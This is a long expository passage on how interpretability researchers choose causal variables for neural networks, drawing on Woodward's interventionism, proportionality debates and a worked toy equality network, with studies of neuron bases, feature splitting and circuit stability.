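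Many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions have a common origin in training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

Woodward's first criterion concerns the effects of changing a variable, which for a neuron are separate from what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) accordingly examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description based on the neuron's triggers, which have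 little in common, does not mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

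Sparsity is another argument for using neurons as the variables. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons they examined had a single or dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

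However, these figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew about twentyfold. A neuron-level causal model of a large network can therefore be sparse in percentage terms and still be far too big to understand.

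Older networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that design flaws made early networks messy, but it means neurons are not good variables in every network.

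The best variables may also differ between parts of one network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, because it has to hold a lot of information. Linsefors doesn't expect them among MLP neurons, because the interference there would be too noisy. The choice of texts is another concern, since a neuron that has one job on ordinary text might have another in situations nobody has yet seen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in such situations.

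### Grouping states by their effects

All these proposals start from a list of candidate variables. In their method, *causal feature learning*, Chalupka and colleagues instead build a *macro-variable*, a coarse variable in which each value groups many fine-grained states.

In their main example, two hidden coin flips determine an image. The image contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. Some behaviour, such as a brain cell firing, is more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar, and also more likely if the first coin landed heads, whatever the image shows. The vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm.

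Suppose the behaviour has a baseline probability of 0.1, a horizontal bar adds 0.5, and heads on the first coin adds 0.3.

| Bars in the image | Probability when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter creates the image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Drawing a vertical bar does not affect the coin, so the last column averages over heads and tails. Grouping images by the correlations in the middle column gives four groups, while grouping them by the effect of manipulation gives two, and the causal variable is whether there is a horizontal bar.

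Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal grouping almost always merges whole correlational groups without splitting any. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. If the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a natural probability of 0.5. They would then fall into one correlational group despite having different effects. Setting such coincidences aside, the theorem justifies a simple procedure:

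1. Observe how likely the behaviour is for each image, and group images with equal probabilities.
2. Pick one image from each group.
3. Present it in an experiment and measure how likely the behaviour is.
4. Assign that result to the whole group, and merge groups with the same result.
5. Train a neural network on these results so that it can classify new images.

The example needs four experiments, no matter how many images there are. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the result as learning the causal grouping from observation instead of experiment. That description is too strong, because the observed probabilities do not show which groups to merge.

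Chalupka and colleagues checked the learned variable by using it to alter images. Their program looked for the smallest change that should affect the behaviour, tested it, and learned from the result. Over twenty rounds, the program's failure rate fell from almost 40% to about 6%, and the program learned to ignore the vertical bars.

If we apply the method to the inputs of the equality network, it returns two groups of eight, according to whether the number of 1s is odd or even. This is correct but only restates the network's answer. To find an intermediate variable, we have to group the states of H1 and H2 instead. We need to compare the answers separately for an equal and an unequal second pair, because if the second pair is random, every state of these units leads to "different" half the time, and grouping by overall probability would put them all together. The separate comparison puts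 (0, 0) in one group and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in another, which gives us the variable "first pair equal?".

### Two variables that agree on every input

This grouping fits two descriptions of the hidden units, "H1 differs from H2" and "H1 + H2 is above 0". They agree on all sixteen inputs. If each unit must be 0 or 1, the descriptions disagree only when both units are 1, which no input produces.

| H1, H2 | H1 differs from H2? | H1 + H2 above 0? | Answer if second pair equal | Answer if second pair unequal |
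|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | same | different |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | different | same |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | different | same |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | different | same |

The network gives the same answers at (1, 1) as at (1, 0) and (0, 1). "H1 + H2 is above 0" predicts this, but "H1 differs from H2" does not. The two are perfectly correlated in ordinary runs, so observing those runs could not distinguish them, but one intervention does.

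The result depends on a detail that can't be observed by running the network on ordinary inputs. If the network includes the extra unit K from the earlier example, which is inactive on every input, it outputs "same" at (1, 1) whether or not the second pair is equal. This matches neither description, so (1, 1) would need its own group.

The two descriptions are interchangeable for explaining the network's answers to actual inputs, because they classify those inputs identically. But "H1 differs from H2" is the wrong variable for predicting what happens when a researcher patches one unit at a time.

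### Is the choice subjective?

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that we cannot sensibly ask whether obesity causes death until we specify an intervention on obesity. It matters how people gain or lose the weight, and over what period. Each intervention corresponds to a different causal question, and the mathematics of causal inference does not determine which to ask.

In 2026 an interpretability researcher applied this demand to language models and concluded that every causal variable is a subjective choice. Suppose someone reports that an attention head makes a model truthful. Overwriting the head's output is a precise operation, but that doesn't show that the output represents truthfulness, or what counts as truthfulness. Someone has to look at examples and judge whether they fit. The choice of variables also limits what researchers can find, because an experiment can test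 only hypotheses that its variables can express. The researcher cites a series of interventions, including DAS, that others later said measured something other than intended. The researcher proposes defining each variable in ordinary language, having a language model apply the definition, having people check samples, and publishing the whole labelling procedure.

One reply comes from *causal representation learning*, which tries to learn causal variables from raw data. The closely related method of causal feature learning supports this reply, because once someone has fixed the behaviour and the fine-grained states, experiments rather than human judgement determine the grouping. The 2026 argument is that such methods only move the subjective choice elsewhere, since researchers still choose the data, the form of the input and assumptions such as the independence of the variables. Chalupka and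 colleagues accept part of this, calling the measure of distance between images, which their program needs to find small changes, "task-specific and crucial". The restriction to rotations in DAS is also a choice, although without some restriction any network could be matched to any algorithm.

The argument also relies on a theorem that observation alone almost never determines the effects of interventions. This is a serious problem in epidemiology but a much smaller one for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on any activation.

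Woodward replies that choosing variables is a matter of means and ends. The ends are broad aims, such as causal explanation or prediction, not a researcher's personal preferences. Whether certain variables serve a given aim is a fact about the system. Woodward grants that two researchers may study different features of the same system, and that they may reasonably prefer variables people can manipulate and measure. He adds that this preference often has an objective basis, since physics explains why we can control the pressure of a gas but not many other quantities we could define for it.

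Other philosophers give practical considerations more weight. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* justifies the choice of variables by the limits of the available data, measurements and modelling techniques. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables but later dropped this restriction. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the relative version, which treats interventionism as a tool for reasoning about manipulation.

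The two sides are closer than the word "subjective" suggests. Under the 2026 argument, people can still share, contest and refine definitions, and experiments can refute causal claims once the variables are fixed. Woodward concedes that we need an aim before we can choose variables. They disagree over whether anything besides human judgment can show that a variable's label is correct. For the equality network, the exact definition of "equal" can show this, because we can check all sixteen inputs against it. In the BERT example, a further experiment showed that the label was wrong. "Truthful" has no exact definition, so someone has to decide which answers count as truthful before any experiment can test the head.

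## How much detail a causal explanation should carry

A variable can describe the right property in too much or too little detail. In a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. We could say that the target's being scarlet caused the pecking, or that its being red did. Both claims meet Woodward's minimal criterion, since changing the target to blue would have prevented the pecking, but the second seems to explain more. Yablo argues that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with just enough detail to account for it.

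Woodward gives Yablo's exact definition, which compares a property C with less specific and more specific ones. C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

1. for every property less specific than C, E would not have occurred if that property had been present without C;
2. for every more specific version of C, E would still have occurred if C had been present without that version.

Red passes both tests. If the target had been coloured but not red, the pigeon would not have pecked, and if it had been another shade of red, the pigeon would still have pecked. Scarlet fails the first test, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet.

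### A condition on truth or on quality?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a causal claim that is not proportional. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* distinguishes three answers. Christian List and Peter Menzies treat such a claim as false. Woodward and Brad Weslake think it can be true but explains less well. Thomas Bontly and Cei Maslen think the problem is that it is unsuitable to assert in conversation. Yablo ties proportionality to causation itself, although Woodward notes that Yablo did not say a claim must be proportional to be true.

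The main objection to making proportionality a condition on truth is that too many ordinary causal claims would be false. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves. On the strict view, "drinking hemlock" is therefore too specific, and it is false that drinking hemlock killed him. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends this view by making proportionality relative to the possibilities under consideration. Normally we compare drinking the hemlock with not drinking it, and ignore the possibility of eating it. On that comparison, drinking it is proportional to his death. Critics reply that people agree about such examples even when nobody has specified the alternatives. McDonald answers that listeners fill in the alternatives, as they do in any conversation, by assuming that the speaker is informative and relevant.

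This lets the hemlock count as a cause, but two other problems remain. First, proportionality comes in degrees, unlike truth. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, show that a coarse cause can be more proportional than a fine one by an arbitrarily small margin, and it would be odd if that margin decided which of them was a cause. Second, causes can be redundant. In the case of Suzy and Billy, Suzy's throw broke the bottle even though the bottle's breaking does not vary with her throw. It is easier to treat proportionality as a measure of how well a true causal claim explains than as a condition for its truth.

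### From condition P to condition P\*

In 2010 Woodward restated proportionality in terms of variables, as condition P, which says that a causal claim should ideally (a) convey accurate information about when the effect would take each of its possible states, and (b) convey only such information, so that every change in the cause variable goes with a change in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both conditions for the pigeon's pecking, but one with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" doesn't, because the pigeon pecks at some targets that are not scarlet.

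*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) describes a variable that satisfies P but explains poorly. Its two values are "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet targets and not at cyan ones, so the values correspond exactly to pecking and not pecking. But someone who knew only this would not know whether the pigeon pecks at crimson or green targets. A variable like this can be constructed for any event that has a cause, by pairing the exact state the cause was in with another exact state that would have prevented the event. P can therefore be satisfied at any level of detail.

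Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected from the other side in 2012, arguing that clause (b) rules out some good explanations. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, then X's being 3 surely caused Y to be 6, and citing that cause is a good explanation. But it violates clause (b), because changing X from 3 to 22 makes no difference to Y.

Woodward accepts both objections and replaces P with P\*. Under P\*, we should prefer, other things being equal, whichever causal claim most fully displays what the effect depends on, among those that meet the minimal criterion. A claim can fall short by implying a dependence that doesn't exist (falsity) or by leaving out one that does (omission). The scarlet-or-cyan claim is true but omits every other colour, so "red or not red" is better. Shapiro and Sober's rule omits nothing, so it satisfies P\*.

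P\* is comparative, and it applies only once someone has specified the effect. A variable with a separate value for every shade, combined with a rule stating which shades make the pigeon peck, displays exactly the same dependence as "red or not red", so P\* gives no reason to prefer the coarse variable. Woodward concludes that proportionality permits coarse variables but does not require them. We may ignore the difference between scarlet and crimson because, once we know that the target is red, the exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking.

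Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is not entirely convinced that Woodward should have given up clause (b), and still thinks "red" may be better than the full list of shades. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives a reason for sometimes preferring the finer variable. Suppose a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that can hold 20 pounds. We could explain this with a variable for whether the weight exceeds 20 pounds, or with the weight itself and a separate rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The two-valued variable is useful only for this hook, but we can also use the weight for other purposes, such as working out the cost of shipping or whether a 40-pound hook would do. In his reply to Hitchcock, Woodward agrees that explaining different effects can require different levels of detail, and that a model covering several effects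 may need the finer variable. This is less of a problem in thermodynamics, because temperature, pressure and volume have the right level of detail for explaining one another.

### The long list of causes

Franklin-Hall argues that an explanation can cover too many possible causes. In one example, the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A variable that is "true" if the target is red or any of these other things happens, and "false" otherwise, lines up with pecking better than colour alone does. If covering more of the circumstances that matter makes an explanation better, the best explanation might cite this variable. By the same reasoning, we should explain a fall in the number of rabbits by citing foxes or floods or hunters or influenza or an earthquake, but ecologists cite only the foxes. Franklin-Hall says the long list induces "a kind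 of explanatory hypoxia" because it specifies so little about what actually happened.

Requiring the relation to hold under many background conditions does not help, because one can write the necessary conditions into the list ("a red target in good light, or food where the air circulates, or ..."), and the resulting contrived relation holds everywhere. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists must limit which variables are admissible. One way would be to allow only natural properties, but she is wary of this because in practice we would identify the natural properties from whatever variables scientists already use.

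Woodward replies that the list mixes up variables and their values. A target cannot be red and green at once, so these are two values of one variable. But someone can tickle the pigeon while showing it a red target, or do either without the other, so colour and tickling are separate variables. A model that keeps them separate can represent, for instance, that a blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling, while a model that lumps them together can't. Several variables therefore satisfy P\* better than one long disjunction.

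Blanchard starts from the aim of explaining a single event, which for an interventionist means identifying changes that would have prevented it. Replacing "scarlet rather than cyan" with "red rather than not red" loses no such information, because making the target cyan is one way of making it not red. Nobody was tickling or feeding the pigeon, so changing the target's colour alone would have prevented the pecking. Replacing "red" with the long list loses this information, because the list implies only that the pigeon would not have pecked if someone had ensured that there was no red target, no tickling and no food. Blanchard therefore counts wider coverage as a merit only if the added circumstances are alternatives to the original ones, as crimson is to scarlet.

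This makes the list no better an explanation than "red", but not yet a worse one. Blanchard adds that the list leaves open the possibility that tickling made the pigeon peck. If it had, preventing the tickling would have prevented the pecking. In fact, preventing the tickling would have made no difference, so the list suggests changes that would have been useless. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* objects that, without a further account of which variables are legitimate, this argument threatens to treat many ordinary causes as disjunctions.

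Both replies allow long lists of causes in general explanations. Blanchard finds it perfectly appropriate to answer "Why do pigeons peck?" by mentioning all the ways it can come about, and Woodward agrees that tickling matters to that question even if it had nothing to do with a particular peck. The replies also allow some disjunctions. If the pigeon had learned to peck at red and yellow, "red or yellow" would be the proportional cause, since these are alternative colours. The survey regards this as another case of spurious generality, but "red or yellow" is the right answer for anyone who wants to know when the pigeon will peck.

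### The grain of the equality network

Suppose the second pair of inputs to the equality network is equal. The answer is then "different" exactly when the first pair is unequal.

| First pair | H1, H2 | H1 active? | First pair unequal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no | no | same |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no | same |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | different |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | no | yes | different |

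"H1 is active" corresponds to "scarlet". It is a true cause of the answer, but it omits the last row, where H2 produces the answer. "The first pair is unequal" covers both rows. The counterpart of scarlet-or-cyan is a variable whose only values are the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 0). These values match the two answers exactly, but we couldn't use the variable to predict the answer when the network receives 0, 1. We could also give the exact values of H1 and H2, with the rule that the answer is "different" if either is above zero. Under P\*, this explanation and "the first pair is unequal" are equally good.

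How much detail an explanation needs can depend on which effect we are explaining. If both pairs can vary and we want to explain the answer, we only need to know whether exactly one pair is unequal. But to explain the number Y, we need to know how many pairs are unequal, because Y differs between the case where both pairs are equal and the case where both are unequal, even though the answer is "same" in both.

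Whether "H1 or H2 is active" lists separate causes, like "red or tickled", depends on how we choose the variables. A researcher can overwrite either unit without changing the other, so by Woodward's test they are distinct variables. Only H1 made a difference on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, so by Blanchard's argument "H1 is active" is the better explanation of that one output. This treatment suits someone who patches one unit at a time. But if we treat the hidden state for the first pair as a single variable, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are alternative values, like scarlet and crimson, and "unequal" is the better description. That treatment suits someone who wants to know how the answer depends on the input.

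### When features split

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses a level of detail by setting the number of features in its *dictionary*. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters in such strings, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers called this *feature splitting*. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found it in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of about 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, while the dictionary of 4 million had two and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven.

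Features do not always split cleanly. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate the first letter of a word. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B seemed to respond to words beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short". A narrower feature for "short" indicated the first letter instead. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption* and confirmed it in hundreds of sparse autoencoders. Their results suggest that changing the size of the dictionary, or how many features are active at once, will not fix it.

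Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features in a large dictionary are basic units. Using a dictionary of 49,152 features for GPT-2 small, they trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each feature's direction from a set of 2,304 smaller parts, with about four for each feature. The rebuilt directions accounted for about 55% of the variation in the originals. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that no size of dictionary gives the canonical features, and advised researchers either to look for them by other methods or to choose the size that suits the task.

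We can use proportionality to judge how much detail suits a task. Suppose we want to explain why a model continues a string in base64 rather than returning to English, and that all base64 strings have the same effect on this. The single base64 feature then corresponds to "red", and the feature for digits to "scarlet". An ablation might show that the digits feature matters, but an explanation that cited only that feature would miss that strings of letters have the same effect. If we want to explain which character comes next, the difference between letters and digits may matter, and if it does, the single feature is too coarse.

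So a stated behaviour can show that a grain is too coarse, or that one narrow feature is not the whole cause. However, it does not determine a unique grain, because P\* sets a minimum level of detail but no maximum. The three narrow features, with a rule that any of them leads to more base64, display the same dependence as the broad feature, and eleven or a hundred features would too, given the right rule. A dictionary meant for many behaviours must be fine enough for the behaviour that needs the most detail, so it also faces Hitchcock's problem with the picture.

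Absorption is worse than splitting because it makes the coarse description false of the feature it labels. A researcher who calls a feature "starts with S" will expect it to respond to "short", but it doesn't if a separate "short" feature has absorbed that case. Adding the "short" feature to the explanation repairs the omission but turns the explanation into a list. On Woodward's view, the list is acceptable if the two features remain separate variables, since one can ablate either without the other. But an explanation with an exception for every absorbed word shows the dependence much less clearly than "the word starts with S" would.

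### Measuring proportionality

Gebharter and Eronen turn Woodward's original condition P into a number. They use *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. For a cause C and an effect E, the score is

(H(E | C) + H(C | E)) / H(C, E).

H(E | C) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains after an intervention has set the cause. H(C | E) is the uncertainty about the cause that remains for someone who knows the effect, and H(C, E) is the uncertainty about both together. A score of 0 means a perfect one-to-one match. The first term corresponds to clause (a) of P, and the second to clause (b). They also measure how far the cause controls the effect, as the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes:

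(H(E) − H(E | C)) / H(E).

We can apply both measures to the pigeon. Let the target be scarlet, crimson, cyan or green, each with a probability of one quarter.

| Cause variable | H(E \| C) | H(C \| E) | Score (0 is best) | Control (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet or not | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| exact shade | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| red or not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score ranks "red" above the exact shade, as Yablo would, but the measure of control ranks them equally, as P\* does. Gebharter and Eronen argue that by dropping clause (b), Woodward has in effect abandoned proportionality and now relies on control alone.

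Gebharter and Eronen also show that a better score can go with a worse explanation. In one of their examples, a coarse cause has two values, each covering two equally likely fine states. The two fine states under the first value produce the effect with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, so grouping them hides a real difference. Both states under the second value produce it with a probability of 0.2. The coarse cause scores better than the fine one (0.915 against 0.931, where lower is better) because it avoids more unnecessary detail, but it gives less control (0.158 against 0.195). In general, if the fine state determines the coarse one, the coarse variable can never give more control than the fine one. They conclude that the coarse explanation is at best equally good, leaving aside practical advantages such as being easier to use.

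Neither number solves Franklin-Hall's original problem, because both depend on a set of possibilities that someone has to choose. If the only possible targets are scarlet and cyan, the scarlet-or-cyan variable has a perfect score of 0 and perfect control. McDonald makes the same point with a factory that produces paint chips in just those two colours, where the variable omits nothing. For an interpretability researcher, the set of possibilities is the set of prompts, and a feature that fits a behaviour perfectly on a narrow set may turn out to be too specific, like scarlet, on a wider one.

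### Is grain only a matter of convenience?

Some philosophers would say that we prefer explanations with the right amount of detail because they are more helpful. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model an explanation as a message from a speaker to a listener. The listener knows that something happened and assigns a probability to each causal situation that might have produced it. A literal-minded listener who hears "because of X" rules out the situations in which X was not an actual cause. The speaker chooses what to say by predicting this response, and a more sophisticated listener interprets the message knowing that the speaker chose it this way. Harding and colleagues argue that these exchanges give rise to familiar virtues of explanations that earlier theories had to build in.

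In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she has just been in Rome. Her answer is a good explanation if Bob can work out that it was sunny there, but a worse one if he knows that it rained all week or already knew about the trip. This approach makes proportionality in the pigeon example a kind of helpfulness. "Because it was red" is more useful than "because it was scarlet" to someone who must predict how the pigeon will respond to a crimson target. But someone who already knows the pigeon's habits and wants to know which target came up learns more from "scarlet".

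Michael Strevens, by contrast, thinks philosophers of explanation should study such facts about communication only to correct for them, as astronomers study how the atmosphere distorts starlight. If he is right, the account explains why people say "red" but not why red is the better cause to cite.

Woodward grants that our interests determine which effect we want to explain, as on any theory of explanation, and that our limitations determine which explanations we can produce and compare. But whether a difference in detail matters to that effect depends on the world. The pigeon, for example, pecks at crimson whatever our interests are. Similarly, we choose whether to explain the equality network's answer or the number Y, but we have to run the network to find out whether the case with two unequal pairs needs its own value.

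Woodward's appeal to our limitations has less force for neural networks than for pigeons. According to the survey, he uses it to avoid the conclusion that fundamental physics would satisfy P\* best, since nobody ever has the physical explanation available. For a network, the fine detail is recorded, and a researcher can often state both a rule for thousands of activations and a rule for one feature. If both display the same dependence, P\* counts them as equal. Preferring the single feature then rests on economy, which the clause Woodward dropped was meant to secure, or on what a particular reader can use. Although that preference is pragmatic, experiments can refute the claim that using the single feature loses nothing relevant, by finding two states that the feature groups together but that lead to different behaviour.

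## How widely a mechanism holds: invariance, stability and depth

A causal claim can carry the right amount of detail and still hold only in special circumstances. Interventionists distinguish two ways a causal relation can hold more widely. It is *invariant* if it continues to hold when someone manipulates its cause-variable, and *stable* if it continues to hold when background conditions change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) counts something as a background condition if the values of the cause and the effect carry no information about it. For example, pressing the accelerator makes a car speed up only if a working cable links the pedal to the engine. The pedal's position doesn't reveal whether the cable works, so the cable belongs to the background.

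An explanation needs some invariance, and stability alone is not enough. Woodward gives the example of a pocket that contains only dimes. The generalisation "all the coins in this pocket are dimes" is stable under many changes, such as a change in the weather. But it is not invariant, because putting a penny into the pocket does not turn the penny into a dime. Being in the pocket therefore doesn't explain why any of the coins is a dime.

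### Depth as answers to more what-if questions

Above this minimum, invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use these degrees to define explanatory *depth*. One explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation lets us correctly answer more what-if questions about the system we want to explain. They look for generality across other possible states of that same system, whereas older theories looked for generalisations that cover many other systems.

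Galileo's law of free fall relates the height from which an object falls to the time it takes to land. The law fails for an object dropped on Mars, or from a height that is large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's laws yield a formula that includes the mass and radius of the planet as variables, so we can also use it to work out how long the fall would have taken if the Earth had been heavier. Making a variable of something that the old generalisation left in the background is, according to Hitchcock and Woodward, perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

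They add that a generalisation can also be more accurate, hold over a wider range of values, or depend less on how someone changes the cause. A formula that predicts a plant's height from its total water and fertiliser will fail if all the water arrives on the last day of the growing season. Using the amount of water for each week instead of the total would improve the formula. These virtues can conflict, since a deep theory of plant growth might predict a particular plant's height less accurately than a simple formula fitted to data.

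### Where the equality network's rule breaks down

So far, every input to the equality network has been 0 or 1. On those inputs, the network follows the rule that if both pairs are unequal, the answer is "same". We can also give it other numbers, in which case a is the size of the difference between x1 and x2, and b is the size of the difference between x3 and x4.

| a | b | Larger divided by smaller | Y | Answer |
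|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | same |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.189 | same |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | −0.0099 | same |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.00801 | different |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.01 | different |

Both pairs are unequal in every row, yet the rule fails in the last two. To see why, write M for the larger difference and m for the smaller. Then |a − b| is M − m, and a + b is M + m, so

Y = (M − m) − 0.99(M + m) = 0.01M − 1.99m.

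Y is above 0 exactly when M is more than 199 times m. The network therefore compares the sizes of the two differences and outputs "different" if one is more than 199 times the other, rather than checking whether both pairs are unequal.

This formula gives a deeper explanation than the rule because it covers the cases where the rule fails and explains why the rule works on inputs of 0 and 1, where two unequal pairs always have a ratio of 1. It also covers equal pairs. If one pair is equal, m is 0 and any positive M is enough for "different".

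We can go one step deeper by treating the weight 0.99 as a variable, c. The limit is then (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 199 when c is 0.99, 19 when c is 0.9, and 3 when c is 0.5. On inputs of 0 and 1, however, any c with 0 ≤ c < 1 always gives the right answer. The simple rule is therefore very stable under changes to this weight, while the limit is very sensitive to them.

Whether the failure at 199 shows a lack of invariance or of stability depends on which variables we choose. If the cause-variable is "second pair unequal?", the size of the difference is a background condition, so the rule is unstable. If the cause-variable is b itself, reducing b from 1 to 0.001 is an intervention on the cause, so the rule has a limited range of invariance. Hitchcock and Woodward treat the two descriptions as closely related, since a generalisation is sensitive to its background when it omits a relevant variable.

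### Breadth and guidance

There are two ways to repair a rule that has exceptions. Suppose a gene leads people to go bungee-jumping, but only if they can afford it and live near a suitable bridge. Blanchard and colleagues note that we could replace the rule with "the gene causes risk-taking", which also holds for people who drive recklessly instead. They call this virtue *breadth*. Or we could add the conditions the rule needs, as when we replace "high cholesterol causes heart disease" with "high LDL cholesterol causes heart disease". The new rule holds in the same cases as the old one but specifies those cases, a virtue they call *guidance*.

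Hitchcock and Woodward's theory of depth has been read as capturing only guidance, which is how many what-if questions a claim answers, and not breadth. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing a blood clot, but other things, such as smoking, can cause the clot too. "Clots cause blockages" is therefore broader than "pregnancy causes blockages". Yet neither claim answers more what-if questions than the other, since one answers questions about clots and the other answers questions about pregnancy.

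In 2010, Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski proposed a longer list of dimensions for assessing an explanation: how insensitive it is to background conditions, how precisely it specifies what it explains, how accurate it is, how well it fits with other knowledge, and how easily people can grasp and use it. Blanchard and colleagues argue that the first dimension is breadth and that the list omits guidance.

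For the equality network, adding "if every input is 0 or 1" to the simple rule gives guidance and leaves the rule almost as easy to use. The formula with M and m gives more guidance because it locates the exact boundary, but it is harder to apply in one's head. Knowing how a process works often gives guidance too. Blanchard and colleagues point out that someone who knows how one nerve cell passes a chemical signal to another can predict that the signal will fail if a drug already occupies the receptors.

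### Models that agree on every tested input

The limit of 199 also shows how a test can miss what a network computes. As we saw, |a − b| alone gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. But when a is 1 and b is 0.5, it gives "different", while the equality network outputs "same".

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses this kind of case to object to causal abstraction. It considers a model with two inputs that are always equal in the tests, though only one affects the output. The post argues that a simpler model can pass the formal test for a valid abstraction even if it names the wrong input as the cause. The simpler model would then make false predictions when the inputs differed.

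In the discussion below the post, one reader suggests adding an explicit condition, "the two inputs are equal", to the simpler model. The post's author replies that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the model a good account of the mechanism. The author is right, because the irrelevant input fails Woodward's minimal criterion, however well it predicts the output. The condition specifies where the predictions hold, but it does not make that input a cause. The formal test cannot detect that the input is irrelevant because it only uses cases where the two inputs are equal.

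Another reader generalises the point by noting that, for any finite set of inputs, one can construct a model that matches the simpler one on that set but differs from it on the next input. Without further assumptions, tests on inputs therefore never guarantee invariance beyond those inputs. In the equality network, the algebra provides this guarantee because it covers every real number, but nobody has an equally simple formula for a language model.

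### Do circuits survive a change of conditions?

For a trained network, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the task, any further training, the random seed that set the initial weights, and the size of the model. To find out whether a circuit survives a change in one of these, a study should test whether the circuit still works, not just whether the same parts are found again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare tokens contained different connections from those found with common ones, but they worked almost interchangeably. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same condition returned different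 circuits. The same tests did detect the difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran such a test for changes in the prompt. They wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on related variants. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

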